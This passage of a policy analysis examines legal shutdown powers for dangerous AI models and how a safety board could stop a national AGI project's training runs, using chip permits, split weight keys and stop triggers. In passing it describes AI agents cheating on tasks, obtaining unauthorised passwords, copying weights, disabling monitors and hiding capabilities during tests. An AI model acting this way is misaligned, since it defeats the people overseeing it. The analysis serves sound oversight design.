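California went further on 18 November. Governor Gavin Newsom had issued an executive order that told state officials and outside experts to suggest changes to the state's AI safety laws and work out how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report with advice from the experts and the state's emergency services office.

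The report recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to prepare containment plans in advance and have someone verify that they work. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the other main proposals. The state would set minimum safety standards itself, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

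Verified containment plans may turn out to be more useful than the shutdown power. A single off switch works only if the company knows where every copy of the model is running and can reach all of them. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own, so a shutdown has to work there too. With containment, a company could also cut a model's internet access, cancel its passwords, take away its computing power and lock up its weights, so that one failure would not leave the model uncontained. None of this would help with a model whose weights the public can download, because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

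California's plan is the only one here that clearly applies to a model before release, because it caps self-improvement and includes checks during training. It would have covered OpenAI's internal models in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so the state could easily send inspectors.

But these are recommendations, and the legislature would have to turn them into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor would have to sign the bill. Federal law could also interfere. Even if Congress let California keep a shutdown power, the FRONTIER Act as introduced could block some of the audits and incident reports that would help the state decide when to use it.

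| Power or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What it can stop | Review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A risk to national security, such as use by foreign military intelligence | Secretary of Commerce | Exports, and possibly access by foreign nationals | No hearing beforehand; limited court review | Imposed on Anthropic on 12 June and lifted on 30 June |
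| EU AI Act | A breach of the Act, or serious concern about a risk to the EU as a whole | European Commission | Supply of a model in the EU | EU courts | In force; formal investigations in preparation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | Secretary of Homeland Security | Running a model and giving users access | Petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | In a House committee |
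| California's recommendations | An emergency; a separate cap for self-improvement | The state | Running a model, and some kinds of AI development | The legislature would have to decide | No law yet |

### Objections to a shutdown power

Vague triggers are the most obvious weakness of the AI Kill Switch Act. AI agents often pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by cheating on a programming task instead of solving it. Read literally, the bill's definition of loss of control would cover such behavior, so the Secretary could find a covered incident at almost any large AI company in any week.

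The bill deals with this mainly by requiring a response in proportion to the incident. Its rules could include a scale of measures, from slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities to a full shutdown. That limits what the Secretary can order, but not when the Secretary can order it. A clearer trigger, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, is easy to check, but a stop order would then come too late for the first victims. Loss of control is the trigger most likely to allow an earlier order, but it is also the hardest to define. The drafters would do better to keep it and list the kinds of conduct that count, such as a model copying its own weights or breaking into an outside system. The bill already gives a few examples, including a model that gains unauthorized access to its weights.

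Political misuse is harder to prevent through the wording of a law. An official could shut down a company that had criticized the President, or spare one that had donated to the President's campaign. Whatever its motive, the June order shows how easily this could happen, since one official acted against one company without giving it written evidence. Under the Kill Switch bill, the Secretary would have to consult two other officials, but the same President appoints all three. The required report to Congress and the right to go to court are better protection, but a court might take months, and a company could lose most of its customers in that time.

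Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Lieu as saying that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. This is a fairly strong answer to the fear of misuse, because the government would still have some power to stop models without a new law. It has already switched off a model using an export power that Congress wrote for other purposes, and the company had no set procedure for appeal. The bill would give companies deadlines and a court to go to. However, it would not repeal the export power, so a future Secretary of Commerce could still use that quicker route.

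A shutdown also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, according to Anthropic, and some businesses had built it into their own software. Greenberg Traurig advised such companies to find every tool that used the model and prepare to reroute the work. If hospitals or power companies came to depend on one model, switching it off could itself be dangerous.

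The Kill Switch bill would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules. Those rules could require companies to move essential users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which probably prevented much harm. An older model is a poor backup if it has the same fault, but keeping one ready costs little and would make officials less afraid to order a stop.

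Moran, the bill's Republican sponsor, presents it as compatible with rapid progress. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said when he introduced it. The effect on companies depends largely on how often officials would use the power. An order issued after a real loss of control would hurt the industry less than the public reaction to a second loss of control. But every release would be risky if officials issued orders like June's, which was over a jailbreak whose results the company says weaker models could match.

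## What an AI project's safety board would need in law and in practice

The AI Kill Switch Act and California's plan both assume that a company builds the model and the government oversees it, but a government could also build the model itself. According to Lawfare, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended in November 2024 a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported that by June 2026 US officials were also considering public stakes in AI companies.

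The United States might set up a single AGI project, run by a federal agency largely through contractors, much as the Department of Energy runs its weapons plants. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress give such a project a civilian board of technical experts. The President would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but unlike that board's recommendations, their decisions would be binding.

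### Why rules for companies may not bind the project

Most proposals for regulating AI target businesses. The Kill Switch bill, for instance, would exempt a secret project that had no customers. In June Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal law that would cover any developer that trains very large models and spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if it sells nothing. A national project would meet that test if the law counted a federal agency as a developer. But the framework's remedies are fines and limits on deployment. Neither would stop training, and fining a federal agency would only move public money from one account to another.

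State law would probably not help. California's proposed shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). A federal agency that refused to do so could argue that states generally cannot regulate federal operations without Congress's consent.

The President would direct the project and could probably fire the board's members. A reactor regulator can sue a utility that defies an order, but if the AI board sued the project, one part of the executive branch would be suing another, and the President could tell the board to drop the case.

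Outsiders would struggle to sue in the board's place. Federal courts hear a case only from someone with standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, human rights groups and others who challenged secret surveillance lacked standing, because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their messages. People who feared a secret training run would have the same difficulty and might not know about the run, whereas the unions that challenged Fermi 1 could point to a reactor near their members' homes.

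### Three legal tools

Congress could make it a crime for any federal employee or contractor to start a large training run without the board's written certificate. An engineer whose manager wanted an uncertified run would then have a good reason to refuse. Only a new law could repeal the prohibition, but the President can pardon offenders and directs the Justice Department, which would decide whether to prosecute. The President's lawyers might also argue that the law interferes with command of the armed forces. That argument would be harder to win if the statute named each forbidden act, because courts are most sceptical of a President who defies an express law.

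Congress could also put a spending bar in a budget law, forbidding the project to use the money for any listed act without a certificate. An official who knowingly spends money that Congress has not made available commits a crime under the Antideficiency Act, although prosecutors seem never to have charged anyone. Since 2011, Congress has used a similar bar to limit NASA's joint work with China. Later versions let NASA go ahead if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work would not give away sensitive technology. NASA signs that certificate itself, whereas the AI project would need the board's signature.

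A project that already owns its chips needs little new money for another run, so a bar on spending would have to cover salaries and electricity as well as equipment. Budget laws usually last a year, which gives Congress a regular chance to examine the project, but the bar lapses if Congress leaves it out of the next bill.

Government contracts already contain a quicker tool, the standard *Stop-Work Order* clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). It lets the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, halt all or part of the work at any time by written order. The contractor must comply immediately. Within 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees, the officer must either cancel the order or terminate the work. If the officer does neither, the contractor has to resume work. The government generally covers the contractor's extra costs, so the contractor has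 less reason to resist than FirstEnergy had at Davis-Besse.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stop Work Order* shows that the contract for this federal research laboratory in New York includes a stop-work clause. The contracting officer, who issues the order, works for the agency that runs the project. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work*, someone senior to that officer must approve the order, and the clause is optional in research contracts. The safety board would have no say unless Congress made the clause mandatory and required the officer to use it whenever the board asked. The clause also cannot stop work by the agency's own employees.

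| Tool | Who controls it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on acts without a certificate | Congress writes it; the Justice Department enforces it | Nobody prosecutes, or the President pardons the offender |
| Spending bar | Congress, usually every year; the agency's finance officials apply it | Congress drops it, or the project uses equipment it has already bought |
| Contract stop-work order | The contracting officer and a superior | The agency never issues one, or lets it lapse |

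Congress should use the ban and the spending bar together. An uncertified run would then need both an engineer willing to start it and a finance official willing to pay for it, and each would be breaking the law.

### Which acts should need a certificate

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the board would decide whether the project may start a large training run, whether it may continue after the main stage of training, and whether staff may use the model internally. It would also decide, each time the project asked, whether to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse calls these points "checkpoints", but "review points" avoids confusion with the saved copies of a model's weights.

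The list should also include release outside the project and any movement of weights to another site or agency. Whoever receives a copy of the weights can run the model where the board has no inspectors. Spies are also a danger. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for more government involvement in securing AI research, says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading US laboratories.

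| Act | What the certificate should settle |
|---|---|
| Starting a large run | Its size and purpose, and the tests along the way |
| Passing a review point | Whether the results so far justify more training |
| Internal use | Which tasks, with what access and monitoring |
| Release outside the project | Who may use the model, and with what safeguards |
| Moving weights | Where they are going, and who will hold copies |

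Each certificate should be narrow. Approval to use a model for summarizing reports, for example, should not let it help design its successor.

The law also has to set how often review points come. AI companies base their schedules on "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. In 2025 OpenAI's rules required new tests each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic used a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind a sixfold one. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI would have to test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. OpenAI's interval is the safest of the three for a project that expects its models to gain abilities without warning.

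### A licence or a 30-day clock

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses something between a licence and a halt order for trials of new drugs. Under its rules in the eCFR, a company may start giving a drug to people 30 days after the agency receives the trial plan, unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". A hold can delay a planned trial or suspend one under way. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days.

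This rule prevents a slow agency from blocking research by doing nothing. It also deals well with missing evidence, since the FDA can hold a trial solely because the plan contains too little information to assess the risk. Such a rule could have helped the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff at Davis-Besse. Once a hold is in place, the default reverses, and the trial remains suspended even if the FDA misses its 30-day deadline for answering the company's complete response.

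The 30-day clock would be dangerous for an AI project's largest runs. If the board lost its quorum, every run would start on day 31 without a review. If the project needed a licence instead, it would have to wait for a quorum, so its director would want the President to fill the seats. A new drug is also usually given to only a few people at first, whereas a model in internal use might reach thousands of computers on its first day.

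The notice period would suit smaller experiments better. A project may run many of these at once to adjust settings or find bugs, and a board that had to approve each one would soon fall behind. The project could instead notify the board ten days ahead, and the board could hold only the few experiments that worried it. The five acts in the table would still need a certificate.

### Evidence, override and restart

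At each review point, the project would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe for a particular use. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority of the board to accept it, which the law could set at four votes on a five-member board. The burden of proof would fall on the project, and good test results might not be enough, because a model may recognize a test and hide what it can do. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will manage to make a watertight safety case for very advanced models before the project can train them, and concludes that pauses will probably be needed. The project should plan and budget for them.

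An emergency stop should require much less evidence than a certificate. "Adequate evidence" of danger, the standard for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's immediate orders, would be a reasonable test. The board should also be able to stop a run if the project has not given it enough information, as the FDA can with a clinical trial.

The stop should remain in force while the project contests it. For companies, Anthropic suggests that emergency measures could lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. That would protect a company from a hasty regulator. But a secret government project might have no court to go to, and if stops lapsed automatically, its director could wait for them to expire.

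A President who is determined to go ahead will usually find a way, so the law should at least require the President to disclose any override of the board to Congress. Only the President should be able to sign the override, which should name the action it permits, give reasons and include the board's objection. The project should not proceed until the responsible committees have received the document, in classified form if necessary. Those committees could not veto the decision, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must pass a law to block an executive action. They could still question officials or cut off the money in the next budget.

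The board's order should also state what the project must do before it can restart. FDA rules let a trial resume once the company corrects the faults the agency identified or otherwise satisfies the agency. For an AI run, the board might ask the project to find the cause of the problem, fix it, and let the board's staff test the fix. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority to resume training. This makes a stop easier to start than to end, which is sensible if short stops do little harm. But the board should have to respond to the project's evidence within a few days.

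### Staff who can see what is happening

Board members cannot judge a safety case without technical staff, and those staff need security clearances. The executive branch controls clearances, and courts rarely interfere with its decisions. Managers could shut out a critical inspector by denying a clearance or claiming the inspector did not need the information. Congress could make this harder by declaring that the board's staff need access to everything in the project and by setting a deadline for their clearances.

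Many of the best engineers would already work for the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting for the board from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. It would also help if the board did not depend on the project for money. According to Lost Coast Outpost, a METR employee told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories they evaluate.

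The board also needs a live copy of the project's test results and computer logs, on machines the board owns. If managers cut off access, as the Department of Energy did in 2026, the board would still have the earlier records. Losing the live feed should itself be grounds for stopping the run, just as losing all tracking data is grounds for destroying a rocket.

Urgent reports need a faster route than a quarterly review. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system that US intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

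Employees may notice a problem before it appears in any report. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, even a junior engineer could halt a run through a designated officer, who would not interact with the model, so that it could not persuade them to let the run continue. A pause longer than about an hour would need a senior official's approval, and the board would have the final say. The time limit would restrict how much a spy could slow the project by misusing this right.

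### Control over chips and credentials

The Federal Aviation Administration could not physically stop SpaceX's SN8 launch. An AI board can avoid this problem by controlling something a run needs. Large runs use thousands of chips, which scheduling software assigns to each job. The project could set this software to refuse any large job without a digital permit from the board, and each permit could expire after 24 hours. If the board did not renew a permit, the job would save its work and stop.

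The project could lock the weights in a similar way, by encrypting them and dividing the key so that nobody could load or copy a model without both the project's part and the board's. The board should also be able to cancel the passwords and digital keys that let the agents use other computer systems.

Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project to cut its data centres off from outside networks for security, so nobody could stop a run remotely. Even the President would have to go through a designated person on site. The board would therefore need its own staff in the building at all hours.

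Someone must also test the controls at full scale. Starship's destruct charges fired as designed in April 2023, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 more seconds. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which led to the November recommendations, asked officials to study a "kill switch" that an independent organization would keep checking. For a run that costs $5 million a day, a one-hour drill would cost about $200,000, plus any work lost since the last save.

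### What a stop must reach

Ending a training run leaves its saved checkpoints intact. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, partly addressed this problem by defining a full shutdown as stopping the training, the model and any versions derived from it that the developer controlled.

The FDA's power to halt drug trials is a useful comparison. When the agency puts an ongoing trial on hold, no new patients may join, and those already taking the drug must stop unless the agency lets them continue for their own safety. If the FDA terminates the trial, the company must also recall or otherwise dispose of its unused supplies of the drug, according to eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*.

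A hold on an AI model should likewise prevent new agents from starting and shut down those already running. The board might let a few finish if stopping them abruptly would be dangerous, as with an agent halfway through repairing a database that other systems rely on. If the board permanently ended the model's development, the project would have to destroy the saved checkpoints, except perhaps one locked copy for investigators.

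What agents leave behind can also have effects after they are shut down. OpenAI's agents wrote notes to each other on a shared server in May 2026, so shutting down the agent that wrote a note would not have stopped another from reading it. The board would need to freeze shared storage and scheduled jobs, cancel any accounts the agents had created, and keep staff from using the agents' code until someone had checked it. To do this, it would need an up-to-date list of every copy of the model and every running agent. Layers of containment like those California recommends would help if the list was incomplete, but the board's order could not stop a copy that someone had already stolen.

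### A 14-day hold

In an invented case, an AI project is partway through a run that costs $5 million a day in chips, power and salaries. The board's staff see in the logs that some agents have obtained a password they should not have. The engineers suspect a harmless bug and need 14 days to find and fix the cause, whether or not the run continues. The board estimates a 0.5% chance that the agents will break out during those 14 days and cause $100 billion of damage, which a hold would prevent.

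Holding the run for all 14 days would cost $70 million. The stopping rule explained earlier justifies the hold if the probability of disaster is above 70 million/(70 million + 100 billion), or about 0.07%. If the probability is 0.5%, going ahead has an expected loss of $500 million, about seven times the cost of the hold. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, each day of running adds about $36 million in expected losses, compared with $5 million for each day of holding.

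If the board can only advise, the director may refuse to stop the run even while accepting the board's risk estimate. Suppose the director counts only 5% of the public's loss, or $5 billion. The director would then stop the run only if the risk exceeded about 1.4%, so at a risk of 0.5% the run continues.

A licence works better, but this run already has its certificate and the next review point is nine days away, so the board cannot stop it until then. If the danger came from internal use instead, the licence would work very well, because the board could refuse to let staff use the model while training continued.

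The board can issue a halt order at once, but the project might take a day to comply while its lawyers read the order and its engineers track down every agent. If the board had direct control, its own staff could stop the run within ten minutes.

| Board's power | Time the run continues | Expected loss from disaster | Cost of the hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, which the director rejects | 14 days | $500 million | None | $500 million |
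| Licence, with a review point on day nine | 9 days | $321 million | $25 million | $346 million |
| Halt order, obeyed after a day | 1 day | $36 million | $65 million | $101 million |
| Direct control | 10 minutes | Less than $1 million | $70 million | About $70 million |

Most of the benefit comes from the legal right to stop a run that already has a certificate. Direct control saves only another $31 million if the project obeys promptly. But if the project argued for a week before complying, the total under the halt order would rise to $285 million. The board therefore needs direct control mainly in case the project delays or refuses.

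### Delay while rivals advance

The $70 million doesn't account for the possible harm of falling behind another country. The project would probably exist to build AGI before America's adversaries do, and Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that it is essential to stop authoritarian states from using AGI to dominate the world. Someone who expects a close race could reasonably consider losing two weeks a serious setback.

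Suppose a rival's victory would also cost the country $100 billion, and a 14-day hold makes it more likely by 0.1 percentage points. This adds $100 million to the cost of the hold and raises the threshold to about 0.17%, so the board should still stop the run. If the hold makes a rival's victory more likely by a full percentage point, the threshold rises to about 1.1%, and the run should continue. Stopping and continuing are equally good if the hold makes a rival's victory more likely by about 0.43 percentage points.

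The result therefore depends mostly on the size of the lead. A two-week delay might decide the race for a project that is only two weeks ahead, but would matter much less to one a year ahead. Also, if winning is worth trillions, $100 billion may be too low an estimate of the damage from losing control of the same technology.

Speed helps less if the rival can steal the results. If *America's Superintelligence Project* is right about Chinese spying, a project that moves fast without fixing its security may be training models that China can steal. A hold that gives the project time to secure the weights could then protect its lead.

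Hastings-Woodhouse wants the government to develop ways of checking whether other countries are keeping an agreement to slow down, perhaps using controls built into AI chips. With such an agreement, a long pause would give foreign rivals much less of an advantage, but the agreement might take years to negotiate, so it would not help with a hold the board orders next week.

The board should leave the judgment about rivals to the President. Its members would be experts on model safety, with no special knowledge of foreign military plans. A President who thinks a rival is about to win can override the hold and state that reason in writing, and Congress can later check whether the race was that close. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that safety and strategy are hard to separate completely, because fear of a rival may make board members more willing to accept risk.

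### When nobody can measure the risk

The 0.5% in the invented case looks more precise than any real estimate would be. Nobody has a well-established method for forecasting AI disasters, and experts disagree widely. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

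The board only has to decide whether the risk is above 0.07%, so it does not need a precise figure. Suppose half of its experts put the risk at 0.01% and the other half at 1%. If the board trusts both groups equally, its estimate should be about 0.5%, and the hold is justified even though half the experts think it unnecessary.

But this reasoning could justify stopping almost anything. Paul Christiano's estimate of a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within a year, across the whole industry, is about 0.15% for any two weeks. A project responsible for even half of that risk would exceed the threshold before anything unusual had happened. A board that applied the rule mechanically would hardly ever let the project run.

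A hold makes a model safer only if people use the time to learn something or repair a fault. The board should therefore state in each order what it wants to find out and how. In the invented case, it wants to know how the agents got the password and whether the repair works. Once it has good answers, it should let the run resume.

The board can also agree in advance on some grounds for stopping, as range safety officers do. It might require an automatic stop if an agent copies the weights, disables a monitor or reaches an outside network. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends tests for abilities that could cause large-scale damage, such as guiding an amateur through building a biological weapon. These triggers will not cover every danger, but once one is met, the engineers could not dismiss it by asking the board to prove that a disaster was likely.

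### A board that abuses its power

A board that can stop a national project might use that power to win unrelated concessions or embarrass a President its members dislike. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that people have called for political control over every major new technology, always in the name of safety or some other public good. Drug companies and others had similar worries when the FDA wrote its rules for clinical holds in 1987. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* reports that a number of comments objected to both the grounds and the procedure. The rules now list the permitted grounds and let a company ask for reconsideration.

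Anthropic suggests a stricter limit for an agency that regulates companies. The agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an independent evaluator's finding of significant risk, not on its own assessment of the danger. That limit is probably too strict for a project's safety board. When the agents obtained the password, nobody had yet broken a reporting rule, and finding an outside evaluator might have taken longer than the 14 days.

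There should be limits on who can stop a run and for how long. One inspector might be able to stop it for a day, after which a majority of the board would have to confirm the stop and explain it in writing. If vacancies left the board without a quorum, the remaining members should still be able to confirm a stop but not to issue a certificate. The board's digital keys should let it stop a run or lock the weights, but never start a run or change a model.

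Needless holds would be easy to notice. Ten in a year would idle the project for 140 days and cost $700 million, so the director would complain, and the President could override the next one. A board that approved everything to please the President would be much harder to notice, because the project would keep running. An inspector general, the independent auditor of a federal agency, could check for this by choosing certificates at random and comparing them with the test results and logs the board had at the time.
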